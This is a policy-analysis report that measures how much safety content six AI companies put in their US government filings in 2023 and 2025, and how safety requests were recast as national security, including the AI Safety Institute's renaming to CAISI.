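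Mowshowitz is a little unfair about testing, since he left out Anthropic's conditional support for a legal requirement. He is right about existential risk, a term Anthropic never used in its March filing. The proposed study of agentic models is a very small response to the danger the company's own forecast implied.

The Harvard view can also be right, because it compares Anthropic with other companies. OpenAI wanted voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws, and Meta's filing didn't contain the word "safety". Anthropic's filing stands out next to those because the company reported its own worrying test results and accepted a possible legal duty. Mowshowitz was comparing Anthropic with what he thought the situation required. He would probably accept the Harvard ranking, since he was far harsher about OpenAI's filing. The 2023 filing supports his view, because Anthropic had asked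 for more in it.

He suspected that Anthropic thought this was the best it could ask for. The July post fits that explanation, as does the company's renewed request to Congress in 2026 for compulsory independent tests. Anthropic also had reason to be careful. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks was replying to a post by Clark and blaming Anthropic for state regulation, not criticising the March filing. But an administration with that view was unlikely to welcome a licence or a registry. Because of Anthropic's caution, an official who read only the six companies' Action Plan filings could have concluded that no leading developer still wanted either one.

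## What have published studies measured?

No published study seems to compare how much the same AI companies wrote about safety in their US policy submissions in 2023 and 2025. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka of Harvard, 2025) classified the responses to the 2025 Action Plan consultation and found little safety advocacy from industry, apart from Anthropic's. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) tracked OpenAI's vocabulary over ten years and found that safety words had become much more common, but it covered the company's website and publications rather than its submissions. Measuring how much one company's submissions changed therefore requires counting the safety content in them.

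### Collections that span several years

The closest study to a direct comparison is *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh at Georgetown University. It collects 36 comments that AI companies sent to federal agencies, including Microsoft's 2023 comment to NTIA and the leading companies' 2025 filings. Dinesh used the 2025 filings to see which requests the White House had adopted, and found, for example, that the Action Plan included Meta's idea of a nationwide permit for data centres. This is some evidence of the companies' influence, but Dinesh did not check whether their requests had changed since 2023.

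*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations at ten agencies. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and comments of the same length from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many. The study groups its results by type of commenter and doesn't break them down by company and year. Citation counts also don't show what a comment was about.

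Tran and colleagues' method is more useful here than their findings. Because agencies ask about different things, they gave each consultation its own baseline in their statistical model. That way, if one notice drew many citations from everybody, they would not mistake that for a habit of business commenters. A researcher could make the same adjustment when measuring safety content, but would need many organisations that had answered both consultations. With only six companies, the researcher would find it very hard to separate a change in the companies from a difference between the notices.

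### How the Harvard study sorted 9,583 comments

Carvão and his co-authors started with all 10,068 responses in the Action Plan docket and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the 9,583 that remained, 16 came from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology companies and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from "Civil Society". Civil Society is very broad and includes private individuals, universities, trade associations and PepsiCo. Big Tech is also broad and includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and ten others, such as Lockheed Martin, Uber and Verizon.

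The researchers had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, give each comment a primary and a secondary label from a list of six "worldviews":

- Accelerationist: wants speed, innovation and deregulation
- Responsible AI Advocate: wants fairness, accountability and transparency
- Open AI Innovator: wants open models and shared data
- Safety Advocate: wants to reduce long-term and catastrophic risks
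- Public Interest AI: wants to protect rights, inclusion and public welfare
- National Security Hawk: sees AI as an asset in defence and global competition

In an initial test, the researchers compared Gemini's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, from OpenAI. The two models agreed about 99 per cent of the time on the type of organisation and about 85 per cent on worldview. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than measured accuracy, because both can make the same mistake. The researchers seem to have refined their instructions after this test to reduce confusion between overlapping labels, so the 85 per cent may not apply to the final version. They corrected a few labels by hand, but both examples they give concern the type of organisation.

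The labels are a weak basis for conclusions about the companies. The 16 Big Tech comments have two labels each, so changing one of those 32 labels would shift the Big Tech results by about three percentage points. Carvão and colleagues also read 45 responses closely, including all 16 from Big Tech, and they draw on that reading when they discuss individual companies.

The researchers concluded that safety advocacy was "largely absent" from industry and called Anthropic a notable exception. The table lists their descriptions of six companies alongside what each company asked for on testing or standards.

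| Company | Worldviews in the Harvard discussion | Request on testing or standards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accelerationist | Voluntary government testing of frontier models |
| Google | Responsible AI Advocate, Accelerationist | Government evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks |
| Amazon | Accelerationist, National Security Hawk | Federal support for the science of capability evaluations |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Advocate, National Security Hawk | Proper funding for NIST's measurement and standards work |
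| Meta | Accelerationist, Open AI Innovator | None known |
| Anthropic | Safety Advocate, National Security Hawk | Government evaluations and a conditional testing duty |

Dinesh quotes Amazon asking for help to advance capability evaluations "for national security risks", a request that PYMNTS left out of its short summary. This is safety content even in the narrow sense, since it concerns tests for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's request is less clearly safety content, because the company's stated reason for funding NIST was that standards would help people adopt AI.

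At least four of the six companies therefore wanted some testing for dangerous capabilities, but only Anthropic is labeled a Safety Advocate. This is partly reasonable, since a worldview is supposed to describe a company's main priorities and testing was a minor subject for the other three. But a company without the label may still have written a page or two about safety.

The only other large company among the Safety Advocates is Intel, which promoted secure hardware, privacy protection and tools for tracing where components come from. These aims have little to do with catastrophic risk. The study also slightly overstates how strict Anthropic's position was. Carvão and colleagues say Anthropic advocated mandatory evaluations, but in the sentence they quote, the company supports a requirement only if there is evidence of critical national security risks.

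### How safety content can end up under the security label

Carvão and his co-authors printed their full instructions to the model, so readers can see where the method could miss safety content. The instructions list typical phrases for each worldview, and "containment" appears under both Safety Advocate and National Security Hawk. The word can mean keeping an AI system under control or holding back a rival country, and the instructions leave out which meaning goes with which label.

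The other safety phrases are "AI safety", "long-term risks", "existential harm", "AI alignment", "robust safeguards" and "safe deployment". None of them refers to tests, evaluations or biological weapons. The security list includes "emerging threats", "adversary", "export controls" and "intelligence agencies". If a company asked intelligence agencies to help test whether a model could help an adversary make a biological weapon, it would be requesting a dangerous-capability evaluation, but the request would match two of the security phrases and none of the safety ones.

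Under a separate rule, the model must choose the National Security Hawk label when a comment emphasises American AI leadership in the context of international competition. Such a comment can get the Responsible AI label only if it is mainly about ethics or fairness; discussing accountability or risk management is not enough. The government had asked for advice on keeping America dominant in AI, so most companies wrote about leadership. For that reason alone, many of them could easily have received National Security Hawk as one of their two labels.

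For example, a company might write five pages about competition with China, five about faster permits and two about testing models for dangerous capabilities. The model would probably label the filing National Security Hawk and Accelerationist, and the results would not reflect the two pages on testing. If the company had filed the same two pages in 2023 without the material on China, that filing might well have received the safety label. Comparing the labels would then suggest that the company had dropped a request it was still making.

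This criticism has limits, because the instructions also tell the model to look for a writer's underlying priorities instead of relying on key phrases. Anthropic also appears in both the safety and the security groups, so one label does not always exclude the other. The researchers did their own reading too, and they are very unlikely to have missed a company asking for a licence. Their finding that industry generally wanted minimal regulation seems sound, but the study is much weaker evidence of how much the companies wrote about dangerous capabilities.

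The study cannot by itself show change over time, because all of its comments come from 2025. Its instructions and data are public, so someone could apply the same labels to the 2023 filings. They would first need to fix the overlap between safety and security. Otherwise, they would partly be measuring how often companies mentioned China.

### What organisations recommended

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted individual recommendations instead of labelling whole comments. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 Action Plan submissions by organisations. It assigned each recommendation to one or more of 20 topics. This method is better at detecting minor topics, since it counts a request for testing even if the rest of the submission is about power lines.

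IFP published counts for eight topics:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Security | 721 | 15% |
| Talent and education | 662 | 14% |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 13% |
| Government procurement | 476 | 10% |
| Basic science | 462 | 10% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |
| Open-source AI | 156 | 3% |

The number of security recommendations and the number of organisations are both 721 by coincidence. The table omits two of the three most popular topics, which were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property.

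The "Evidence of risks" category comes closest to safety content. It covers required testing by developers or outside auditors, incident reporting, research into how models work, and funding for a body such as the AI Safety Institute. About one in eight recommendations fell into this category. Some of the security recommendations also concern safety, such as compulsory red teaming for advanced systems. Many organisations were evidently still willing to raise safety with the Trump administration.

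According to IFP, frontier AI developers tended to concentrate on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and to avoid evidence of risks, ethics and civil rights. All the respondents were answering the same notice, so its wording can't fully explain why the companies avoided these topics. Part of the difference between the companies and the other organisations is unsurprising, since the latter included advocacy groups that exist to raise such concerns.

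IFP's summary gives no numbers for individual companies and does not list the ones it treats as frontier developers. Anthropic is probably among them, and if so, the group's general tendency has at least one exception. IFP also counts each recommendation once, whatever its length or strength, so Anthropic's single sentence about a possible legal duty to test models would count as much as a long proposal for voluntary testing.

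IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, classified about 755 comments in the docket as coming from organisations, while IFP classified 721 that way. IAPP's reviewers noted that many commenters wanted risk-based regulation and some limits on high-risk uses, which the final Action Plan did not provide. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of different groups of respondents. Like IFP's database, these two analyses cover only the 2025 consultation, so they can show which subjects companies neglected that year but not whether the same companies had neglected them in 2023.

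### Safety vocabulary on OpenAI's website

Wilfley and colleagues do have figures for several years. They counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and treated variants such as "safe" and "safety" as one word. These are some of their results:

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or safety | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
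| Risk | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Governance | 0 | 33 | 18 | 5 |

The researchers say the use of safety vocabulary rose "five-fold in 2023–2024", but their table shows a larger increase, sixfold in 2023 and nearly elevenfold by 2024. The 2025 count covers only about seven months. At that pace, the full-year count would be at least 550, below 2024 but well above 2023, when OpenAI was asking NTIA for licensing.

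The trend was different for "alignment" and "governance". OpenAI used "alignment" most in 2022 and "governance" most in 2023, and both had become less common by 2025. This fits its filings better, since by 2025 the company had dropped its licensing proposal and its earlier concern about misalignment. The numbers are small, though, and a few long articles could explain much of the difference.

These are all raw counts, not adjusted for how much OpenAI published each year. If the company wrote five times as many words in 2024 as in 2022, a fivefold rise in uses of "safety" would leave the word's share of the text unchanged. On the website, "safety" also refers to child safety and routine product testing, among other things, so the increase does not measure attention to catastrophic risk.

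*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), the other study that covers a period of years, is also of limited relevance. It analysed 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025. After ChatGPT's launch, the executives generally expressed more faith in technology as a solution to social problems, and their positions moved further apart. A common tactic was to acknowledge a risk and then propose more technology as the answer. Fourteen texts over nine years are too few for a reliable comparison of 2023 with 2025. ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, before both sets of filings, so changes after its launch don't show how the 2025 filings differ from the 2023 ones.

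### Press word counts, and why websites and filings differ

Journalists counted how often a few words appeared in the 2025 filings. Tech Brew, for example, counted "freedom" in OpenAI's filing, and Platformer found "safety" only once each in OpenAI's and Google's filings. Platformer's author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, but anyone can check the count. There seem to be no matching press counts for 2023, so these numbers don't show how the language had changed.

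OpenAI wrote differently for different readers. It used "safety" once in its March filing and "safe" or "safety" more than 300 times on its website in the first seven months of the same year. The website contained far more text, but that probably explains only part of the difference. OpenAI writes its articles for customers, researchers, possible recruits and regulators in many countries, and has reason to describe its safety tests when it releases a product. It wrote the filing for a single administration, whose vice president, JD Vance, had said a month earlier that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

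In a web article, a company mostly describes what it is doing, whereas in a filing it usually asks the government to do something. A company can test its models more thoroughly every year and still oppose a law that would require the tests. It may cite its own testing as proof that the law is unnecessary. OpenAI could therefore mention safety more often on its website while asking for less oversight in its filings, without contradicting itself.

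OpenAI's 2023 comment to NTIA was unusually similar to a web article because much of it described the company's existing practices. That difference in purpose may explain some of the contrast with 2025. A company's website is also a less stable record than a docket because the company can revise it later. OpenAI originally published its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" under the label "Safety & Alignment", but Wilfley and colleagues found that the label had since changed to "Safety".

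## Which companies changed most?

OpenAI changed most. In 2023, about 29 per cent of its filing was safety content, and the company supported compulsory licences for future models. In 2025, the share was about 2 per cent, and OpenAI proposed no binding safety duty. Anthropic's share fell by about as many percentage points, from 48 to 20, but remained far higher than OpenAI's, and Anthropic still accepted one conditional duty. Microsoft may have reduced its support for binding rules as much as OpenAI did, and Google probably changed less. Meta and Amazon cannot be ranked because neither seems to have filed in 2023.

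These percentages come from an original count of the filings' text. No outside researcher has checked them, and another reader could easily get results a few percentage points higher or lower.

### The counting rules

Each paragraph or bullet point counts either in full or not at all. There are two rules for deciding:

- **Strict rule:** a passage counts if it is mainly about catastrophic risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or outside checks on developers. It doesn't count if its main point is to argue against such a check, or if it is about protecting models from theft.
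- **Generous rule:** this adds general discussion of AI accountability, including a company's own safety practices and harms such as bias. It also adds the rest of any policy section that contains a passage passing the strict rule.

For example, OpenAI's 2023 description of how it suspends abusive users counts as safety content only under the generous rule. Filing lengths include introductions and summaries, but not footnotes or the NTIA questions that Anthropic copied into its 2023 comment as headings.

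Text share does not distinguish between voluntary and compulsory proposals, so the comparison records binding duties separately. A binding duty here is a legal requirement, requested or accepted by the company, for developers to test their models, report on them or show that they are safe.

### OpenAI's two filings

All seven headed sections of OpenAI's 2023 comment are about accountability, but only three pass the strict rule.

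| Part of the 2023 comment | Approximate words | Passes the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction and linking text | 730 | No |
| System cards | 260 | No |
| Red teaming | 290 | No |
| Automated evaluations | 100 | No |
| Usage policies | 210 | No |
| Dangerous capabilities | 160 | Yes |
| Independent assessments | 240 | Yes |
| Registration and licensing | 240 | Yes |

The three sections make up about 640 of the comment's 2,200 words, or 29 per cent. The share is 100 per cent under the generous rule, because even the introduction is about accountability.

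The red teaming section was the hardest to classify. Some of the testers came from outside OpenAI, but the company chose them, and the section doesn't mention dangerous capabilities. Counting it would raise the strict share to 41 per cent.

In 2025 Lehane divided OpenAI's 15 pages roughly like this:

- framing and a summary: 5 pages
- preemption: just over 1 page
- export controls: 3 pages
- copyright: 1.5 pages
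- infrastructure: 2.5 pages
- government adoption: 2 pages

None of the five policy sections is mainly about safety. The text on frontier risk is in the preemption section, where three of the six bullets pass the strict rule. They cover voluntary testing on secure federal premises, standards for evaluating frontier models, and intelligence about cyber and CBRN threats. Together they make up about 100 of roughly 5,000 words, or 2 per cent.

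Lehane also suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute and checking foreign models for back doors. Even with those passages, the share would be below 4 per cent. The generous rule adds the rest of the preemption section, its short summary on page 4 and a bullet on technical standards, bringing the share to about 10 per cent.

The share dropped partly because OpenAI wrote more than twice as much in 2025. If it had kept all 640 words of safety content in a filing of 5,000 words, the share would still have fallen to 13 per cent. The greater length accounts for about 16 of the 27 percentage points, and cuts to the safety content account for the other 11.

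Most of those cuts were to text about oversight. In 2023, OpenAI wrote about 480 words on independent assessors and licensing. In 2025 it wrote nothing comparable, unless voluntary testing by the government counts as an independent assessment. Its text on dangerous capabilities shrank less, from about 160 words to 100.

### Anthropic's two filings

Anthropic's 2023 comment has a summary and answers to eleven of NTIA's questions. About 3,300 of its 6,900 words (48 per cent) count as safety content under the strict rule. Much of the rest is about interpretability research, watermarks, bias tests and the ownership of AI-generated work. Almost the whole comment counts under the generous rule, because all of NTIA's questions were about accountability.

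Anthropic's strict share in 2025 was about 20 per cent, and its generous share was about a third. Most of the difference comes from the section on laboratory security, which counts in full under the generous measure because it includes the proposed study on controlling highly agentic models.

Counting recommendations gives nearly the same result and is easier to check. The 2023 answers contain 32 bulleted recommendations, including some repeats, and 16 pass the strict rule. In 2025, five of 30 pass: four on government testing and the one on agentic models. By this measure, the share fell from 50 to 17 per cent.

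Anthropic cut about four-fifths of its strict safety text between its 2023 comment and its 2025 filing, and OpenAI cut about five-sixths. Anthropic started with about five times as much such text as OpenAI and still had around 650 words of it after the cuts. Its 2025 filing was less than half as long as its 2023 comment, so extra material on other subjects can't explain the fall.

### The six companies compared

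The table's page counts for three of the 2023 filings come from Torres's *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*. A blank cell means the company seems not to have filed or the full filing isn't readily available. "None known" means press summaries and published studies of the filing mention no binding safety duty.

| Company and year | Pages | Strict share | Generous share | Binding duty requested or accepted |
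|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023 | 6 | 29% | 100% | Registration and licences for future highly capable models |
| OpenAI 2025 | 15 | 2% | 10% | None |
| Anthropic 2023 | 21 | 48% | 100% | Registration of training runs, outside red teaming, disclosure of tests, halting unsafe releases |
| Anthropic 2025 | 10 | 20% | 33% | Testing, if there is evidence of critical national security risks |
| Google 2023 | 33 | | | Possibly independent risk assessments for high-risk systems |
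| Google 2025 | 12 | 8% | 30% | Documentation for business users, if a government regulates high-risk systems |
| Microsoft 2023 | 16 | | | Licences for foundation models and infrastructure providers |
| Microsoft 2025 | | | | None known |
| Meta 2023 | | | | |
| Meta 2025 | | | | None known |
| Amazon 2023 | | | | |
| Amazon 2025 | | | | None known |

Nearly all of Google's strict safety content in 2025 is on page 10. The generous share is much higher, at 30 per cent, because it counts the whole of the long international policy section that includes that page. The section also covers watermarks and foreign trade barriers, so the generous share overstates Google's interest in safety.

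Google and OpenAI answered the same notice in the same week, but Google's strict share was about four times OpenAI's. OpenAI could have written more about testing without going off topic.

Meta's earliest readily available filing in these consultations is from March 2024, when NTIA asked about open-weight models. Meta promoted open models partly by citing the United Nations' interest and federal agencies that were building tools on Llama 2. A year later it was still mainly arguing for open models, so its position may have changed very little. But using the 2024 filing to fill the 2023 row could overstate Meta's early focus on open models, because the 2023 consultation was about accountability rather than open weights.

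### Ranking by text share

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a text share for both years. Under the strict rule, OpenAI's share fell by 27 percentage points and Anthropic's by 28, a difference too small to rank them by this measure. Coding a few paragraphs differently would reverse the order. For example, counting OpenAI's 2023 section on red teaming would increase its fall to 39 points.

OpenAI also changed most in relative terms, losing about 93 per cent of its original strict share, compared with about 58 per cent for Anthropic. The relative measure seems fairer, because Anthropic's remaining 20 per cent is enough for a reader to learn what the company wanted the government to test and why, while OpenAI's remaining 2 per cent is three bullets in a section about state laws.

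Under the generous rule, the order is the same but the gap is wider, with OpenAI falling by 90 points and Anthropic by 67. OpenAI's fall is therefore the largest, or roughly tied for the largest, under every version of the count, though the size of its lead depends on the rule.

However, a serious weakness of the generous rule is that almost any response to NTIA would score close to 100 per cent, because NTIA asked only about accountability. Google's full 2023 comment probably would have too. If so, Google's share under this rule also fell by about 70 points, slightly more than Anthropic's, even if Google's views on catastrophic risk had hardly changed.

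The strict rule has a different problem, because a company that wrote little about safety at the start can't fall far. A company that gave 5 per cent of its 2023 filing to catastrophic risk and then dropped the subject would fall by only 5 points. Anthropic could cut far more and still write four times as much about the subject as that company ever did. A small fall may therefore mean that a company stayed committed to safety or that it had never said much about it.

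Judging by press summaries, Google's and Microsoft's 2023 comments probably contained little on catastrophic risk, so that share could not have fallen much. It is harder to tell how much they contained on oversight, which also counts under the strict rule. To match OpenAI's 27-point fall, Google would have needed a strict share of 35 per cent in 2023, or about eleven and a half of its 33 pages. That is possible, since the consultation was about audits. Torres reported that Google discussed independent risk assessments, but also used space to explain how ordinary AI in products such as Gmail and Maps differs from generative AI. Any rank for Google would be a guess without the full comment.

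### Ranking by binding duties

OpenAI also changed the most. It went from supporting licensing, the strictest duty in the table, to proposing only a voluntary partnership that would exempt it from state rules on frontier model security.

Microsoft may have moved just as far. Besides licensing, it wanted a "know your customer" system in 2023, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). The system would resemble the rules that make banks check who their customers are to prevent money laundering. That July, Microsoft's voluntary commitments included support for expanded customer checks.

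Press summaries of Microsoft's 2025 filing mention no binding safety duty, but a summary can easily omit one. Torres described Microsoft's six recommendations from 2023 without mentioning licensing, although Search Engine Journal reported a licensing request in the same filing. PYMNTS gave Microsoft's 2025 filing only four bullets. Another licensing request would probably have made news in 2025, but journalists could have missed a smaller duty, such as a requirement to report test results. Microsoft's place next to OpenAI is therefore provisional.

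Support for licensing is also an imperfect measure of concern about safety. Fortune reported that some critics feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. A licence could protect established developers from smaller competitors that can't afford to apply. If that was part of the appeal for OpenAI and Microsoft, their support for licensing in 2023 is weaker evidence that they were worried about catastrophe, and their dropping it is weaker evidence that they had stopped worrying. The ranking considers only which rules a company would accept, whatever its reasons.

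Anthropic changed the third most. It went from requesting several compulsory duties to accepting one that would apply only if there was enough evidence of danger. In 2023 it also suggested that carefully designed liability rules could penalise companies for failing to evaluate their models properly and disclose the risks, but it made no such proposal in 2025.

Anthropic could reasonably be ranked first instead if the measure is how much detailed regulation a company stopped asking for. Its 2023 requests were much more detailed than OpenAI's outline of a licence, and some of them could have applied sooner.

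Anthropic's support for regulation in 2023 had limits. It warned officials not to set fixed standards for AI accountability yet, and for the near term it wanted auditors and developers to treat testing as joint research "rather than a compliance exercise". It also opposed making developers solely liable for every harm. The best reason for ranking OpenAI's change above Anthropic's is that in 2025 Anthropic would still accept a conditional testing duty, while OpenAI proposed no duties.

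Google ranks fourth because it had accepted so little in 2023. According to Torres, Google suggested that businesses using high-risk AI should document their systems and undergo independent risk assessments. It isn't clear whether Google wanted a law to require this, and the duty would have fallen mainly on those businesses, not on the developers of the underlying models.

By 2025 Google was somewhat more openly opposed to regulation. It argued that technical standards may often work better than legal definitions or thresholds because they are easier to update. In a passage about foreign rules, it wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of AI models. Google had never asked for a licence like the one OpenAI had asked for, which would have been such a checkpoint.

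## Was safety restated as national security?

Safety was partly restated as national security. In 2025 OpenAI still wanted the government to help test frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, which it now called national security risks. But it did not restate its earlier concern about misaligned models or its earlier support for licensing in those terms. In June 2025 the Commerce Department similarly removed "safety" from the name of its testing institute but kept much of the testing.

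### Restatement and replacement

A company restates a request when it changes only the name and keeps the same risk, test and institution. For example, it might ask NIST in 2023 for "safety evaluations" to test whether its models help people make nerve agents, and in 2025 ask NIST to run the same test as a "national security evaluation".

A company replaces a safety request when it changes what the request is about. If a company asked NIST in 2025 to check Chinese models for back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system or take data from it), NIST would be testing someone else's product for a different fault. That may be well worth doing, but it wouldn't show whether the requesting company's own models help people make nerve agents.

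A company can also weaken a request while restating it. For example, it might cite the same risk and propose the same nerve agent test in both years, but want the test to be compulsory in 2023 and voluntary in 2025.

### OpenAI's old and new wording

In 2023 OpenAI said that rigorously measuring potentially dangerous capabilities was essential, but it named none. In its 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight models, OpenAI was more specific, describing how it graded its models from low to critical risk in areas including cybersecurity, CBRN threats, autonomous operation and individualised persuasion. It had recently tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and found no significant added risk.

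In 2025 Lehane asked the government to coordinate standards for evaluating frontier models and safeguarding them from "national security risks". He gave cyber and CBRN as examples of risks that models make worse. A test like the one on GPT-4 could be described as a safety test or a national security test, so OpenAI restated its earlier position in these two areas. The 2025 filing omits autonomous operation and persuasion by OpenAI's own models.

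Lehane's phrase also covers dangers to the companies themselves, such as economic espionage by China. A standard that only helped developers keep spies out would fit his wording, though it would not measure what their models can do. He probably wanted both kinds of standard, but an official could provide just one and still claim to have acted on the request.

The passages on outside checks match less well. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that outside assessors might examine a particular deployment, a model at a single point in time, or a company's governance and risk management. In 2025 Lehane proposed testing models at federal agencies' secure facilities, where officials could learn about the models' risks and about capabilities that would serve American interests. The 2025 proposal does not include a review of the company's governance and risk management.

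The public would probably learn less too. In 2023, OpenAI argued that independent assessments could strengthen accountability and transparency, whereas Lehane promised companies strong protection for any information they shared. The new arrangement is better in one respect, because federal testers would be more independent than the outside testers OpenAI chose for itself in 2023.

Lehane's third proposal was "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute, perhaps as a single "front door" for companies to reach the government's security and economic experts. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), he suggested that companies could voluntarily work with the institute to review their models. OpenAI already had such an arrangement. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements to give the institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, for "AI safety research,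 testing and evaluation".

How to judge this proposal therefore depends on what it is compared with. Lehane was restating the 2024 agreement with an added request for preemption, but compared with the 2023 comment, he was offering voluntary reviews in place of a licence. The new programme would also have created a conflict of interest by helping companies get federal contracts, because officials who had helped a company become a government supplier would have found it awkward to report that its model was dangerous.

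The clearest case of national security replacing safety is Lehane's request to evaluate foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". OpenAI was assessing how well its own models could persuade people in 2024, but in 2025 influence over people appears only as something foreign models might exert.

Little of OpenAI's 2025 filing restates safety as national security, so restatement can't explain much of the fall in the company's safety content. The licensing section, which made up more than a third of the 2023 safety content under the strict rule, has no equivalent in the 2025 filing, even in different terms.

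### A joint filing from all six companies

On 14 March, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) filed its own response to the Action Plan consultation. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its only members were the six companies in this comparison.

The Forum described its work as managing "national security and public safety" risks, mainly from CBRN and advanced cyber threats. It asked the government to:

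- support research on how to measure the capabilities and risks of advanced AI
- develop ways to manage those risks, with NIST and the Energy Department's national laboratories well placed to help
- build places to test models at bodies such as Sandia National Laboratories
- work with foreign testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which had itself exchanged "Safety" for "Security" a month earlier
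- support voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release

The Forum's submission comes close to purely restating safety as national security. It was mostly about the kind of models the Forum's members build, the tests were for dangerous capabilities, and NIST was the obvious institution to involve, as it had been for Anthropic in 2023. The Forum also kept the word "safety", pairing national security with public safety five times and writing of "the science of AI security and safety", so it evidently thought officials could tolerate the term.

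The Forum also used security language without making an argument about a race. It did not mention China or ask for relief from state laws, and its only remark about foreign models was that more testing would show how others might use them.

A joint filing is weak evidence of what any one member wanted, since it tends to include only what no member objects to. The Forum's filing, for instance, omits Anthropic's conditional support for compulsory testing. Some members may also have left testing to the Forum and used their own filings for energy and copyright. If so, their individual filings understate how much testing they would have welcomed. The Forum requested no binding rules, however, so the individual filings don't understate support for those.

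### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department had centered the institute on safety. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, from May 2024, gives the institute's two core principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science. The institute's first goal was to advance that science.

On 3 June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity,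 biosecurity and chemical weapons.

This part is restatement, but CAISI also received new tasks. It would compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models, and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The last task is a form of trade policy. An office that tests American models and also argues against foreign rules for them has some reason to play down a bad test result.

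Several of CAISI's tasks resemble requests in OpenAI's March filing, including a single point of contact for industry, voluntary testing and checks on foreign models. OpenAI may have influenced the department, or both may have picked up ideas already common in Washington.

People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Paulo Carvão (2025), who worked on the Harvard study of the Action Plan comments, was more doubtful. The day after the announcement, he saw a continued commitment to standards but a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". He also found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick had complained of regulation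 "under the guise of national security" and then promised that AI systems would meet national security standards.

A month later Carvão described the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about the testing for weapons and cyberattacks, which continued. But the department had dropped the science of safety as a stated goal and added several tasks that serve competition, so Carvão was right about the priorities.

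### Which risks survived the change of name

The table shows where each text names a risk. The first column of answers combines OpenAI's 2023 comment with its 2024 comment on open-weight models.

| Risk | OpenAI, 2023–24 | OpenAI, 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | CAISI's tasks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
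| Theft of models | Security as a possible licence condition | Yes | Security of models in general | Security of AI systems in general |
| Models operating on their own | Yes | No | No | No |
| Misaligned models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Back doors in foreign models | None known | Yes | No | Yes |

The risks that carried over all involve an enemy who wants to make a weapon, break into a network or steal a model, and national security agencies exist to stop such people. Misalignment and bias disappeared. A misaligned model could do great harm without any enemy, and bias usually harms people without a foreign attacker. Anthropic discussed bias at length in 2023, but neither the Forum nor the Commerce Department mentioned it in these 2025 texts.

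Security language can include loss of control. Biden's 2023 order treated models that evade human control as a security danger, and in its 2025 filing Anthropic asked the Director of National Intelligence to help study control of highly agentic models. "Demonstrable risks" could also include a model that copies itself in a laboratory test. Most officials and companies still left the subject out.

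Concern about model theft remained, but the justification changed. In 2023 OpenAI suggested state-of-the-art security as a licence condition for models that might endanger the public. In 2025 Lehane wanted data centres abroad to guard model weights mainly to protect American intellectual property. The security measures might be identical, but a company that worries about property will guard its most valuable model, which may not be its most dangerous one.

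### The case for security language

The political argument for using national security terms is that a government that disliked talk of AI safety might still fund tests of whether a model helps terrorists. The name of the office running the tests doesn't change the results. If supporters of testing had insisted on the word "safety", they might have lost the staff, the agreements with companies and the tests.

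The Forum pointed out that the government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN threats that no one else has. "National security" therefore accurately describes work on these threats, and the companies would have had good reason to use the term under any president.

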